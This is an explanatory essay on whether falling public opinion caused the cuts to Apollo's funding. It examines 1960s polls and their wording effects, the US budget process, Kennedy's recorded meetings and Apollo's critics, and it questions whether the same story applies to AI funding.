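# Public opinion and the funding of large science programmes: Apollo, later cases and the comparison with AI

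## What is the comparison between the space race and AI?

The space race was the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union, from the late 1950s to the end of the 1960s, to reach each milestone in space first. The largest programme in the race was Apollo, through which NASA, the American civilian space agency, landed twelve astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. After 1972, nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit until April 2026, when the crew of Artemis II flew around the Moon.

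A popular explanation for that long gap is about public opinion, and it goes in three steps. NASA had a run of early triumphs. The public, once it had watched men walk on the Moon, turned away. Then the funding collapsed. The same story now turns up in arguments about AI, which has had triumphs of its own and whose public is souring. Pandey (2026), in *AI's four colliding crises*, wrote of a "trust collapse" and listed safety scares, political blows, financial turmoil and leadership scandals as threats to the industry's rise. (Apollo has rivals as a precedent: the AI critic Gary Marcus prefers the Vietnam War, in *Could generative AI turn out to be the tech industry's Vietnam?*)

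Accounts of Apollo differ on who was to blame for the decline in support that followed. The standard account, which Konicki and Pethokoukis describe and dispute in The New Atlantis (2022), is that Americans wanted to beat the Soviets, did so, and "quickly lost interest". David Meerman Scott and Richard Jurek, public-relations men who wrote *Marketing the Moon*, blame NASA for not selling itself. In a passage quoted in Distillations' *Waning Interest* (2016), they argue that humans have not been to Mars because of "a marketing failure". The Planetary Society, an American organisation that promotes space exploration, writes in its guide to NASA's budget that space "lost political support" after the race was won, which readers can easily mistake for a claim that it lost public support.

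The belief has had some influence inside NASA. In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (2003), the historian Roger Launius recalls that within weeks of joining the agency in November 1990 he was hearing that all would be well if NASA had the popular support of the 1960s. The Space Review's *The value of public interest in spaceflight* describes a near-obsessive interest in polls among space advocates, who hope that if public support rises, budgets will too.

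The story bundles together three claims:

1. Public opinion of the space programme fell after its early successes.
2. That fall caused the cuts.
3. The same thing will happen to AI.

Each of these claims could be true even if the other two were false. Launius found that for most of the 1960s a majority did not think Apollo was worth its cost, so public support had less room to fall. Prospect's *Who is this moron, flying around?* recounts that television networks cut their coverage of the last two Apollo missions, and that in 1974 the Chicago Tribune ran the headline "Whatever Happened to Neil Whosis?". Those are signs of fading attention, but not necessarily of falling support for funding, since people who stop watching Moon landings may still want the government to pay for them, and devoted viewers may think the money is wasted.

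Even if public support for Apollo did fall, the cuts might have had another cause. Neufeld (2023), in *Back to the Moon ... to stay?*, thinks Apollo's end was "foreordained" because its purpose was to win a race, and the race was over. Gangale (2026), in *Apollo, Artemis, and beyond*, blames the cost of Vietnam and the social movements of the 1960s, and warns against blaming only President Nixon. He also holds that politicians can lead only where the public is willing to go. This brings his argument closer to the popular account that viewers got bored after the first landing, but he is describing a change in the whole culture over a decade.

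Even a proven link between public opinion and NASA's budget would not show that opinion affects AI funding. Congress votes on NASA's budget every year, but most of AI's money comes from companies, and no legislature votes on it. A hostile public might also find some way to deprive AI of money or permission, even if it never did so to Apollo.

### From Sputnik to the last landing

The race began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States founded NASA the following year. In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space, and in the same month an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. On 25 May President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA was then two and a half years old, and its astronauts had spent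 a total of fifteen minutes in space.

NASA prepared for Apollo with two smaller programmes: Mercury, which flew one astronaut at a time, and Gemini, which flew two. A fire on the launch pad in January 1967 killed the first Apollo crew and delayed the programme by more than a year. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969 while some 650 million people watched, according to Clio and the Contemporary's *Reflecting on Apollo in the Age of Artemis* (2026). NASA attempted six more landings, five of which succeeded. The last crew, Apollo 17, splashed down in the Pacific on 19 December 1972.

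NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion, while other data published in that decade gave $19.4 billion. To explain the difference, Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society went back through NASA's budget submissions for fiscal years 1961 to 1974 for *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (2019). He found that spacecraft, rockets, development and operations cost $20.6 billion. Ground facilities, salaries and overheads, which the lower figures leave out, bring the total to $25.8 billion. Including Gemini and the robotic probes that scouted the Moon raises it to $28 billion.

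The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* converts the $25.8 billion to about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, while BGR's *How Much Did NASA's Apollo Program Actually Cost The US?* converts it to about $189 billion. The first uses an index of aerospace prices, so it estimates what NASA would have to pay for the same work now. The second uses the consumer price index, which tracks the prices of what households buy. Comparisons between Apollo and current spending on AI should name the index, because the choice changes Apollo's cost by about $120 billion.

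Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the landing that supposedly began the decline. This timing is weaker evidence against the popular account than it seems, because large engineering projects normally cost most while people are still designing and building the hardware. Some of the fall after 1966 would have happened however strongly the public supported the programme.

### Why Kennedy chose the Moon

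The best evidence on how Apollo began suggests that popular enthusiasm had little to do with it, which makes it less likely that the programme ended because that enthusiasm faded. Kennedy secretly recorded a meeting about NASA's budget in the Cabinet Room on 21 November 1962, and the JFK Library (2001) released the 73-minute tape nearly forty years later.

The meeting arose from a dispute between James Webb, the head of NASA, and Brainerd Holmes, who ran its human spaceflight programme. Holmes wanted more than $400 million extra that year to keep Apollo on schedule. Webb had refused, and *Time* magazine had reported the disagreement. Kennedy wanted to know what the money would achieve, and Webb doubted it would bring the landing forward much.

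Kennedy asked Webb whether the Moon landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb said it was one of several. Kennedy disagreed, according to Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*. He said that satellites, weather and space science were desirable but could wait six or nine months, while the landing could not: "This is, whether we like it or not, in a sense a race." He compared the $7 million the government was spending on desalination with the $7 billion it was spending on space, and said that nobody would choose those priorities if it weren't for the defence implications and the Soviet Union having made the Moon "a test of the system".

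Soon after, Kennedy said NASA had to be clear that Apollo came first, because otherwise the country should not be spending so much. The reason he gave became famous: "I'm not that interested in space." He said he thought space research was good and deserved "reasonable amounts of money", but that this did not justify "these fantastic expenditures which wreck our budget". In context, the remark is an argument for putting Apollo ahead of everything else NASA did, though it sounds like indifference to Apollo when quoted alone.

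Public opinion came up when Webb told the president that there was "a wide public sentiment coming along in this country for preeminence in space", and Kennedy replied that the Moon was the way to prove preeminence. A little later Webb warned that the administration would lose support if it ranked Apollo above all else. Kennedy interrupted several times to ask whose support, and Webb answered "the brainy people in industry and in the universities". They hardly discussed voters. Webb was worried about scientists and executives, and in other parts of the conversation about Congress, where he said NASA had so far won unanimous votes in committee and on the House floor.

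One conversation eighteen months after the decision could mislead, but Kennedy's other actions are consistent with it. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, he approved no significant increase for Apollo when he first took office, and changed his mind only after Gagarin's flight. Ten days after announcing the Moon goal, he suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the two countries go together, and he repeated the offer at the United Nations in September 1963. These offers are weak evidence of his motives, because a president who cared mainly about exploration might also have made them. His reluctance to spend more before Gagarin's flight is stronger evidence that exploration was not his main motive.

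There is some evidence on the other side. In another 1963 recording, which the JFK Library (2011) released, Kennedy told Webb he worried that without a military use the programme would "look like a stunt". He said the country was in "mid-journey" and everybody was asking why it was making the trip. So he noticed the doubters, looked for a better justification and hoped people would be glad at the end.

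Apollo's position in Congress became more secure after Kennedy's death. Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, credits President Lyndon Johnson's pressure on legislators and his party's very large majorities. But a programme justified mainly by beating a rival loses that justification once it wins, so Apollo would have faced this problem in 1969 whether or not the public mood had changed.

### How Congress funds a science agency

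Public opinion can lead to a budget cut only if it influences someone who decides on the budget. In the United States, several people make these decisions, at different times.

The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only through an appropriation, a law permitting an agency to commit a given sum (Saturno 2023, *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*). An agency such as NASA prepares its budget request under guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It normally submits the request in September, thirteen months before the fiscal year begins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Executive Agencies in Budget Development*. OMB settles the figure, and the president sends the whole budget to Congress around the first Monday in February.

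That document is not binding. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, describes the next steps in its guide *Federal Budgeting and Appropriations Process*. Subcommittees of the House and Senate hold hearings and write their own spending bills, the two chambers reconcile them, and the president signs the result. If this is not done by 1 October, Congress needs to pass a stopgap law to continue funding.

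Congress can approve a budget very different from the one the White House requests. For fiscal 2026 the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24 per cent, according to *Budget of NASA* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Congress appropriated $24.4 billion, close to the previous year's $24.8 billion.

NASA then signs contracts, which commit the money, and pays the bills as the work gets done. These payments are called outlays, and they come after the appropriation, sometimes by years. A drop in outlays therefore results from an earlier decision, and any argument that public opinion caused the drop has to rest on polls taken before that decision.

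The timing of the federal budget also conflicts with the popular account. In the 1960s the fiscal year began on 1 July, so fiscal 1970 was three weeks old when Armstrong stepped onto the Moon, and officials had drafted the request for it in 1968. Congress could still trim that year's bill, but fiscal 1971 was the first budget that officials could plan from the start with the public's reaction to the landing in mind.

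Public opinion can reduce a programme's funding in two obvious ways. A president who expects voters to resent the programme can ask for less money, and members of Congress who hear complaints from constituents can vote for less. Voters can also replace either in an election. NASA is more exposed to cuts than many parts of government because its money is discretionary non-defence spending, the part of the budget outside the military that Congress sets each year. Pensions and most other social spending continue under standing law. When money is short, NASA competes with a fairly small group of other programmes, and a politician may cut its budget without disliking it.

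Neufeld, however, points out that budget officials and appropriators tend out of habit to treat an agency's existing share of the budget as its fair share, and that usually only a national crisis changes that share much. He counts one such crisis for NASA, the one that produced Apollo.

### What a poll can and cannot tell a politician

Public opinion here means what representative samples of the population say in polls. Protesters, newspaper columnists and scientists may hold strong views about a programme that differ greatly from the public's.

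Poll results depend on how the question is worded, which researchers call a wording effect. An article on KTVZ, an Oregon news station, describes a 2003 survey on sending astronauts back to the Moon in which support was 22 points lower when the question mentioned "spending billions of dollars". Neither result is the true one, because people can like a programme and dislike its cost. Launius notes that Americans are notorious for supporting programmes in principle while opposing the spending needed to run them.

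Polls on whether people support funding also don't measure salience, which is how important an issue is to someone compared with other issues. Konicki and Pethokoukis report that when pollsters asked Americans in 2021 to rate twenty-six possible priorities for the new administration, space research came second to last. Voters who think NASA gets too much money, or who mildly approve of its funding, give a member of Congress little reason to act if they would never choose a candidate on that basis.

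The people most likely to voice their views on an issue belong to the attentive public, who are very interested in the issue and feel well informed about it. For space, this group is small. A later study by Launius, whose abstract Cowing (2018) reprinted in *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal*, describes a small base of supporters who push NASA's work forward, a small group of opponents, and a much larger group who accept whatever the country is already doing. Most respondents in any national poll about space come from this last group, and they are the least likely to write to Congress about it.

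## Was Apollo popular while it was under way?

Apollo was never very popular, and its support in any given year's polls depended heavily on whether pollsters mentioned money. Americans split roughly evenly when asked only about landing on the Moon, though a few polls found clear majorities in favour. When pollsters stated the cost, more people were usually against the programme than for it, both before and after the landing.

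No polling company asked the same question about Apollo throughout the 1960s, so tracing a trend means comparing answers to different questions. The fullest collection of polls is in Dick's *Historical Studies in the Societal Impact of Spaceflight* (2015), a NASA volume in which the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge went back to the raw data of many old polls. The National Research Council's *Pathways to Exploration* (2014) prints the exact wording of several questions. The figures for 1964 come from Gisler and Sornette (2008), in *Bubbles in Society*, the 1970 result from Konicki and Pethokoukis in The New Atlantis, and one of the 1967 results from Good Morning America.

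| Date | Pollster | What people were judging | For | Against | Price named? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | Gallup | Spending $40 billion to send a man to the Moon | 33% | 58% | Yes | Bainbridge |
| January 1962 | Opinion Research Corporation | The need to land an American astronaut on the Moon | 52% (some or urgent need) | 42% (little or none) | No | Bainbridge |
| November 1962 or 1963 (Bainbridge gives both) | Harris | Kennedy's aim of a man on the Moon by 1970 | 42% | 42% | No | Bainbridge |
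| March–April 1963 | Opinion Research Corporation | The need to land an American astronaut on the Moon | 53% | 42% | No | Bainbridge |
| Spring and autumn 1964 | Not named | Landing an American on the Moon (original wording unknown) | 64–69% | Not given | Unknown | Gisler and Sornette |
| June 1965 | Harris | The pace of a Moon programme that could cost $40 billion | 56% (keep or speed up) | 35% (slow or end) | Yes | Bainbridge |
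| April or July 1967 | Harris | Whether the space programme is worth $4 billion a year | 33% | 55% | Yes | Bainbridge |
| July 1967 | Harris | The effort to land a man on the Moon | 43% | 46% | No | Good Morning America |
| January 1969 | Harris | The aim of landing a man on the Moon | 39% | 49% | No | Bainbridge |
| June 1969 | Harris | The aim of landing a man on the Moon | 50% | 42% | No | Bainbridge |
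| June 1969 | Harris | Whether the space programme is worth $4 billion a year | 35% | 56% | Yes | Bainbridge |
| July 1969 | Not named | Whether Apollo was worth its cost | 53% | Not given | Unknown | Launius |
| April 1970 | Harris | Whether the landing was worth $4 billion a year for nine years | 39% | 56% | Yes | The New Atlantis |

In 1961, Gallup's interviewers told people that a Moon trip would cost "40 billion dollars—or an average of about $225 per person" and asked whether they would like to see the money spent. Gallup published the results six days after Kennedy's speech to Congress, under the headline "Kennedy Must Convince Public of Value of Moon Shot Project".

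The easiest poll results to compare come from yes-or-no questions that stated a yearly or total price. Support was 33 per cent in 1961, 33 per cent in 1967, 35 per cent in June 1969 and 39 per cent in April 1970, so it was highest after the landing. But the rise was small, and by 1970 Harris was asking about money already spent, which people may accept more easily than future spending. It is therefore safer to conclude that support did not fall than that it grew.

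The prices in these questions were also too high. Apollo cost $25.8 billion, but Gallup quoted $40 billion in 1961, when it could hardly have known the final cost. Harris had less excuse in 1970 for quoting $4 billion a year for nine years, which came to $36 billion, about 40 per cent more than the true figure. Four billion dollars was roughly what all of NASA received in a year in the mid-1960s, while Apollo's own share peaked at just under $3 billion, according to Gisler and Sornette. The people who told Harris that the landing had not been worth it were therefore judging a more expensive programme than the real one. We don't know how many would have changed their minds at the right price, but it was probably not many, since few people have much feel for the difference between $26 billion and $36 billion.

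In Harris's June 1965 poll, 56 per cent wanted the Moon programme to continue at its current pace or go faster, even after hearing the $40 billion figure. That looks like an exception, but only 18 per cent wanted it to go faster. The other 38 per cent chose to leave it as it was, an option that a yes-or-no question doesn't include. When Gallup asked about spending on space exploration that month, 16 per cent wanted more, 42 per cent the same and 33 per cent less. Bainbridge remarks that an optimist can add the first two numbers and announce a majority for the space programme, while a pessimist can point out that twice as many people wanted cuts as increases.

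In June 1965 Harris also recorded people's reasons, which pollsters rarely did. Some who wanted to end the programme thought there were "enough problems here on Earth", and others said that if God had wanted man on the Moon, man would already be there. People who wanted to speed Apollo up mentioned knowledge, prestige and beating the Soviets, but another reason was to "get it over with", so support for going faster did not always mean enthusiasm.

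### How much difference the wording made

The clearest measurement of how wording affects answers on this subject comes from a 2003 survey about going back to the Moon. Gallup conducted it for CNN and USA Today over three days that December and randomly split respondents into two groups. When it asked one group about a new American programme to put astronauts on the Moon, 53 per cent were in favour. When it asked the other about "the U.S. government spending billions of dollars to send astronauts to the moon", 67 per cent were against. *Would you go to the moon?* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) reports a 22-point gap in support between the groups, which puts support in the second group at 31 per cent.

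Because Gallup assigned people at random, the two groups should have differed only by chance. If each had about 500 people, a typical size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than six points, so most of the 22 points must have come from the difference in wording. The mention of cost may not explain the whole effect, because the second version also included the words "the U.S. government", and some people probably reacted to that.

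Harris came close to running this experiment on Apollo in June 1969, when it put both kinds of question to the same 1,589 people. Fifty per cent favoured landing a man on the Moon, and 35 per cent thought the space programme was worth $4 billion a year. At least 15 per cent, therefore, favoured the landing but did not say the programme was worth the money. The gap in 1967 was about ten points (43 per cent against 33), though the records for that year are inconsistent. Bainbridge dates the cost question to April, while the National Research Council dates it to July in its main text and to April in its appendix. Bainbridge also prints identical percentages for the cost and landing questions, which looks like a copying error.

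A few words can matter so much because, according to the National Research Council, many people have no settled view on a subject that doesn't interest them much. Rather than admit this to an interviewer, they make up an answer from whatever comes to mind, which is often something the interviewer has just mentioned. They might think about astronauts if the question mentions them, or about taxes if it mentions billions of dollars.

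Some changes of wording make little difference. In 1987 the Roper polling company mentioned President Reagan's budget in its question about space spending and the General Social Survey did not, yet 17 per cent wanted more spending in one survey and 16 per cent in the other. Both questions were about spending, however, and the large gaps are between questions that mention money and those that don't.

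Konicki and Pethokoukis think it is unanswerable whether polls that remind people of the costs deserve more credence than polls that don't. They may be right in general, but the popular account of Apollo is about its budget, and people who liked the idea of a Moon landing but did not want to pay for one did little to support that budget. Poll questions that mentioned a price are therefore the better guide here, even though the price they gave was too high.

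### Launius's thesis and the polls of 1964

Launius has done more than anyone to spread the view that Apollo seldom had majority support. He finds that more than half the public thought Apollo worth its expense only in July 1969, and he calls that 53 per cent "measly", given that they had just watched the Moon landing. On the separate question of whether the government should pay for human trips to the Moon, he finds a majority in favour only in October 1965. Raymond Bauer, whom Bainbridge quotes, had already written in 1969 that no poll had ever "indicated strong general support" for the space programme. Bainbridge thinks this may be slightly too categorical, depending on what "strong" means.

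The 1964 figures are the hardest to reconcile with Launius's account. According to Gisler and Sornette, polls in the spring and autumn of that year found that between 64 and 69 per cent of the public were in favour of landing an American on the Moon, and 78 per cent wanted Apollo to keep its current pace or speed up. This is much stronger than lukewarm support, but Gisler and Sornette do not name the pollster or give the question. Bainbridge's series of 1960s polls does not include these results, so readers cannot check from either work what people were asked.

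If the pollster did not mention the cost, the 1964 figures are easier to explain. Mentioning the cost lowered support by about 10 points in 1967, 15 in June 1969 and 22 in 2003. Subtracting 10 to 22 points from the 1964 figures leaves 42 to 59 per cent. This is a crude estimate, but it suggests that opinion would have been split almost evenly in a 1964 poll that mentioned the cost, and 1964 would still have been one of Apollo's better years. The 78 per cent includes everyone who was content to leave the programme as it was, and such people made up most of the equivalent group in Harris's 1965 poll.

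Gisler and Sornette's reading of the polls also warrants some caution. They argue that Apollo was a "societal bubble", a spell of collective over-enthusiasm in which people take risks they would normally refuse, and high approval suits that argument. In their conclusions they describe the public of summer 1965 as "66% positive". A third of the public then wanted cuts, so Gisler and Sornette appear to have counted everybody else as a supporter, including the 9 per cent who told Gallup they had no opinion.

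Launius overstates his side too. He writes that between 45 and 60 per cent of Americans believed throughout the decade that the government was spending too much on space. Later in the same article he reports figures below that range, with one third wanting to cut the space budget in the summer of 1965 and 40 per cent three and a half years later. He also gives little attention to polls that asked about approval without mentioning money. In 1962 and 1963, Opinion Research Corporation found that small majorities saw a need to go to the Moon, and the Marist Poll cites a 1969 General Electric survey in which 68 per cent approved of America's attempt to send a man into space.

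In *Selling Outer Space*, a study of the media and Apollo's funding from 1961 to 1963, James Kauffman argues that Americans were fascinated by the Moon mission and that this encouraged Congress to spend. Many people certainly were fascinated. Gisler and Sornette mention launches that drew hundreds of thousands of spectators, and shops that sold large numbers of space toys after each flight in 1962. But people who travel to see a launch are keener on rockets than most, so the crowds are weak evidence of what the wider public thought. Polls from the same years show that the public was close to evenly divided on whether to go to the Moon.

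Launius is right that, with an exception or two, most Americans were unwilling to say Apollo was worth the money. But he overstates the opposition if he means that most of them disapproved of going to the Moon.

### What people would rather have spent the money on

In October 1965 Harris asked people to choose between spending $4 billion a year on space and spending it on something else. Space lost every time, even though this was the only month in which Launius finds a majority for going to the Moon. It lost to reducing the national debt by 54 per cent to 46, and to another tax cut by 51 to 49. Medicare, slum clearance and desalination, Kennedy's own example in 1962, also beat it by modest margins.

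Konicki and Pethokoukis point out that these results can also be read the other way. At least 42 per cent preferred space to each alternative, including some very popular ones. That is a large minority for a programme that brought no direct benefit to most of the people paying for it. They also warn that this poll was unusually favourable to space, so the true minority was probably smaller.

Harris got a more lopsided result in January 1969, a month after Apollo 8 flew around the Moon, by asking which of eleven government activities people would cut first if one had to go. Space came top with 41 per cent, followed by the war in Vietnam with 18 per cent and welfare with under 10. The question exaggerates the hostility, since people may be fond of the space programme and still choose it because it seems the least painful thing to lose. But such a low priority is still a serious problem for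 an agency that depends on a yearly appropriation.

A poll in six cities that the New York Times reported at the end of 1967 similarly found that residents wanted to tackle pollution and poverty before spending more on space. According to Launius, they also favoured job training for unskilled workers and "national beautification" over space.

### Few people cared about beating the Russians

Most of the public did not find the race with the Soviet Union very pressing. In a Gallup poll in October 1964, 26 per cent said the country should "go all out to beat the Russians" to the Moon, and 66 per cent said this was not too important. Gallup asked a milder question in February 1967, and 33 per cent said it was important to try to send a man to the Moon before Russia did.

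The 1964 question probably makes people look more indifferent than they were, because it offered only a choice between an all-out effort and not caring much. It had no option for someone who wanted to win at a reasonable price. Gallup (1999), looking back at its own archive, cites a 1965 poll in which 39 per cent thought the United States should do everything possible to be first on the Moon, regardless of cost. More people agreed with that statement than had chosen an all-out effort in 1964, even though it was stronger. Still, none of these polls found a majority for racing to the Moon.

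In June 1961, two months after Gagarin's flight, 51 per cent of Americans told Gallup that it was very important to be ahead of Russia in space exploration, and another 21 per cent said it was fairly important. This question was about space in general, and people can want their country to be ahead without wanting it to hurry to the Moon, so the drop from 51 per cent to 26 partly reflects the difference between the questions. Some of the drop may be real, because Americans had become more confident that their country was ahead. In 1961 they were evenly split, at 38 per cent each, over which country was further ahead in space research. By June 1965, 47 per cent thought the United States was ahead and 24 per cent thought Russia was.

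That same month Harris asked people whether it mattered to them that the Russians had been ahead, and 54 per cent said "not at all". Harris also asked how they felt about the first spacewalk, which the cosmonaut Aleksei Leonov had made a few months earlier. The largest group, 38 per cent, said it had made no impression on them, while 28 per cent were proud that mankind had taken a major step and 18 per cent were worried that it showed how far ahead the Russians were.

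To find out how much of Apollo's support depended on the rivalry, Harris then asked people whether they would continue the space programme at its present rate if the Russians were not in space. In 1967, about a quarter of those who thought the programme worth its cost would have opposed continuing at that rate without the Russians. By January 1969, 91 per cent of the programme's supporters would still have continued without a rival. Konicki and Pethokoukis made a similar comparison and concluded that the race added only slightly to public support. They acknowledge that the method is rough, because the two questions differ in more than the mention of Russia.

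This makes the standard account of Apollo's decline less convincing. Kennedy cared about the race, but only a minority of the public ever cared much about reaching the Moon first, so winning cannot have removed most people's reason for supporting the programme.

### The brief rise after Apollo 8

One long series of polls asked whether the United States should do more in space or less, and for most of the late 1960s "less" was comfortably ahead. Apollo's best result came near the end of 1968, when Apollo 8 flew and the two answers drew level at about 30 per cent each, according to Scientific American's *Apollo 8*. In 1969, before Apollo 11 reached the Moon, "more" fell back to about 20 per cent and "less" rose to about 40.

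Howard McCurdy, a historian of space policy, gave Scientific American two reasons for the peak. Apollo 8 was the first flight to take people from the Earth to another body, so in one respect Apollo 11 repeated it. It was also emotionally powerful, because the crew read aloud from the Book of Genesis while orbiting the Moon on Christmas Eve. The timing must have helped too, since Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy had been assassinated that year and the Vietnam War had not ended. Gisler and Sornette recount that the astronauts later received a telegram reading "You saved 1968".

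The size of the rise is harder to establish. Harris polled again in January 1969, only weeks after the flight, and found 39 per cent in favour of landing on the Moon and 49 per cent opposed, slightly worse for Apollo than the 43 and 46 per cent of July 1967. (Bainbridge also gives a figure for how many thought the programme worth its cost that January, but it is not used here because it is lower than his 1967 figure, yet he describes it as four points higher than after the Apollo 1 fire.) Either enthusiasm had faded within a month, or people who were moved by the flight wanted more done in space without changing their minds about the landing. In either case, the flight's success did not win the programme many lasting supporters.

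The popular account that people grew bored with Moon landings cannot explain the fall in public support by the spring of 1969, because the first landing was not until July of that year.

### Opinion after the landing

The landing did produce a burst of goodwill. In June 1969, 35 per cent had thought the space programme worth $4 billion a year. In July, 53 per cent thought Apollo worth its cost, and by the following April the figure was 39 per cent. The three questions may well not be comparable, because Launius does not give the wording behind the 53 per cent, and a question without a dollar figure could account for much of the 18-point jump. If they are comparable, support had returned to roughly its June level by April, and starting the story in July 1969 makes the end of a temporary rise look like a public turning away from the Moon.

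Even at the height of the celebrations, most people did not support going further. Gallup began interviewing on 24 July, the day the Apollo 11 crew splashed down, and asked whether the country should set aside money to try to land an astronaut on Mars. Thirty-nine per cent were in favour and 53 per cent against. Around the same time, Harris asked about several possible next steps. Thirty-two per cent favoured a permanent space station with a hundred people on board and 34 per cent favoured a scientific base of the same size on the Moon, but more people opposed each proposal than supported it.

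Americans admired the Moon landing, but a great many of them thought one landing was enough. In the autumn of 1969, 49 per cent named it as the most outstanding thing to happen anywhere in the world that year, about four times as many as named anything else, according to Edwards-Levy.

Polls on whether to do more or less in space do show opinion worsening after the landing, and they are the best evidence for the popular account. *The New Demographics of Space* (Michaud 1986) reports that the share who wanted to do less rose from about 40 per cent before the landing to about half the population in 1969 and 1970, and stayed there until the mid-1970s. The General Social Survey began asking about space in 1973, when 61 per cent thought the country was spending too much on it.

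But that growth had started at least three years before the landing. Michaud finds that "do less" answers on space rose quickly through 1966 and 1967, the years of the Apollo 1 fire, the growing war in Vietnam and the first cuts to NASA's budget. After a short break around Apollo 8, they began rising again. The public was lukewarm about Apollo from the beginning. Most people said in 1961 that it was not worth the money, and most still said so in 1970.

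## Who objected to Apollo, and how did its defenders answer?

Apollo's organised critics included scientists, conservatives and civil rights leaders, who wanted the money for very different things. Opposition in Congress and the press peaked early, in the spring and summer of 1963. That March, Webb asked Congress for $5.7 billion, 54 per cent more than a year earlier. According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history, it was the first NASA budget request to meet significant resistance.

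### Scientists who preferred robots

Philip Abelson, the editor of the journal *Science*, made the scientific case against Apollo in an editorial that April. He argued that uncrewed probes could collect more and better data about the Moon for about one per cent of the cost. The first crew would probably not include a trained scientist, which made the trip worth even less as research. Supporters also pointed to military advantages and to inventions that industry could reuse, but Abelson thought neither could justify the expense.

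Later that year he informally surveyed other scientists and reported that an overwhelming number opposed the landing. He expected "two or three television spectaculars" and little of lasting value, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. His survey is weak evidence, because a declared opponent is more likely to ask people who agree with him. But a 1964 poll of scientists also found little enthusiasm for the space programme, so he was probably right that most of them leaned against the landing.

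In June the Senate space committee heard ten scientists, starting with Abelson. They broadly agreed that Kennedy's deadline encouraged waste and that many other national problems deserved equal attention, but not that Apollo was distorting American science. Warren Weaver of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation sent the committee a list of what $30 billion would buy instead. It included a 10 per cent pay rise for every American teacher for ten years, $10 million for each of 200 small colleges, ten new medical schools and complete universities for 53 developing countries, with $100 million left over to inform the public about science. Weaver thought $30 billion was "undoubtedly an underestimate" of Apollo's cost, but in 1973 NASA told Congress the figure was $25.4 billion.

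Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy head, replied that the agency had never claimed science was the only reason for going to the Moon. This was a fair answer to scientists who felt misled, and Kennedy had told Webb much the same in private. But in giving it, Dryden conceded most of what Abelson had said about value for money.

Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist whom the National Library of Medicine lists among the committee's witnesses, had a better reply. He suggested that popular enthusiasm for space exploration could bring in money for far more research than the public would ever pay for on its own. If he was right, comparing the science per dollar was misleading, because there would be less money to spend without astronauts. The budget was consistent with this for a while. Authorised funding for space science grew from $617.5 million in fiscal 1964 to $664.9 million in fiscal 1966, while Apollo was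 growing too.

In the year after the Apollo 1 fire, Lederberg wrote in *Demands of Vietnam Hobble Our Steps to Outer World* that budget cuts had left Apollo almost intact, at about $2.5 billion, and had fallen mostly on space science and planetary exploration. In September 1969, he insisted in *Value of Sending Men to Mars Is Vastly Outweighed by Cost* that no scientific group had ever given space technology a high priority at the expense of basic science or domestic needs.

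### Etzioni, Schlafly and the word "moondoggle"

Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at Columbia University, published *The Moon-Doggle* in 1964. The title plays on "boondoggle", a wasteful public project. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had coined the term "moon-doggle" three years earlier, according to Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing* (2025). According to The Space Review's *Coping with the closing*, Etzioni complained that the race to the Moon distorted the priorities of science policy, that NASA was helping the Air Force to militarise space, and that landing people on the Moon had little value in itself.

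Etzioni supported going into space, but with uncrewed craft close to the Earth, where he expected weather and intelligence satellites to bring the greatest benefits. In *Obama's space*, Etzioni (2008) claimed that history had been "surprisingly kind" to his thesis. He has a good case on the practical benefits, but he had also argued that the landing would not impress the world, which is hard to reconcile with an audience of about 650 million.

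Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist, and Chester Ward, a retired rear admiral, used the same insult in their book *Strike from Space*, but they objected that NASA was taking the military's money, whereas Etzioni thought it was too useful to the military. They wrote that prestige projects left "only the crumbs" for the military space programmes on which American survival depended. They believed the Soviets had stayed out of the Moon race knowing it had no military value. Scientific American's *Exploring Space Can Unite the U.S.* recounts that many military leaders also opposed human spaceflight because they wanted the resources for ballistic missiles.

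Congress gave defence $47.2 billion for fiscal 1964, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Moon Trip Proposal Adds to NASA's Troubles* (1963). That was about nine times NASA's $5.1 billion, so Apollo can hardly have been a major reason for any weakness in defence as a whole. The comparison does not rule out Schlafly and Ward's narrower claim that military work in space was underfunded.

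Former President Eisenhower, a different kind of conservative critic, said anybody who would spend $40 billion on a Moon race for the sake of prestige was "nuts". He believed existing forces could defend the country, disliked the haste of a race, and did not think Apollo was worth the taxes.

Liberals could also use the Cold War to argue against Apollo. The Federation of American Scientists quoted a speaker who, in October 1963, called for moving the money saved on Apollo to education and employment. The speaker asked who would be ahead "in the worldwide struggle for the minds of men" if by 1970 the Russians had reached the Moon, while the United States had built the best public schools, renovated its cities and relieved poverty and disease. This directly challenged Kennedy's view of the Moon as the test of the two systems.

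Apollo's critics nearly won a budget cut in the Senate. In June 1964, Senator William Fulbright proposed cutting Apollo by 10 per cent, and his amendment failed by 38 votes to 42 (Voteview, *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 414*). The House of Representatives had approved NASA's programme by six to one in August 1963. A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology judged the critics "few and ineffective", which fits the House vote better than the Senate one.

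### Kennedy's doubts in September 1963

Kennedy privately raised several of the critics' objections when he met Webb at the White House on 18 September 1963. The JFK Library has published excerpts from his recording of the meeting. Kennedy was thinking about the 1964 election. NASA had nothing dramatic planned for the next fourteen months, a landing would not happen while he was president, and he said that "right now space has lost a lot of its glamour". He expected "open season" on the programme unless the Russians did something spectacular. Webb agreed that the programme's lack of political appeal was a real problem.

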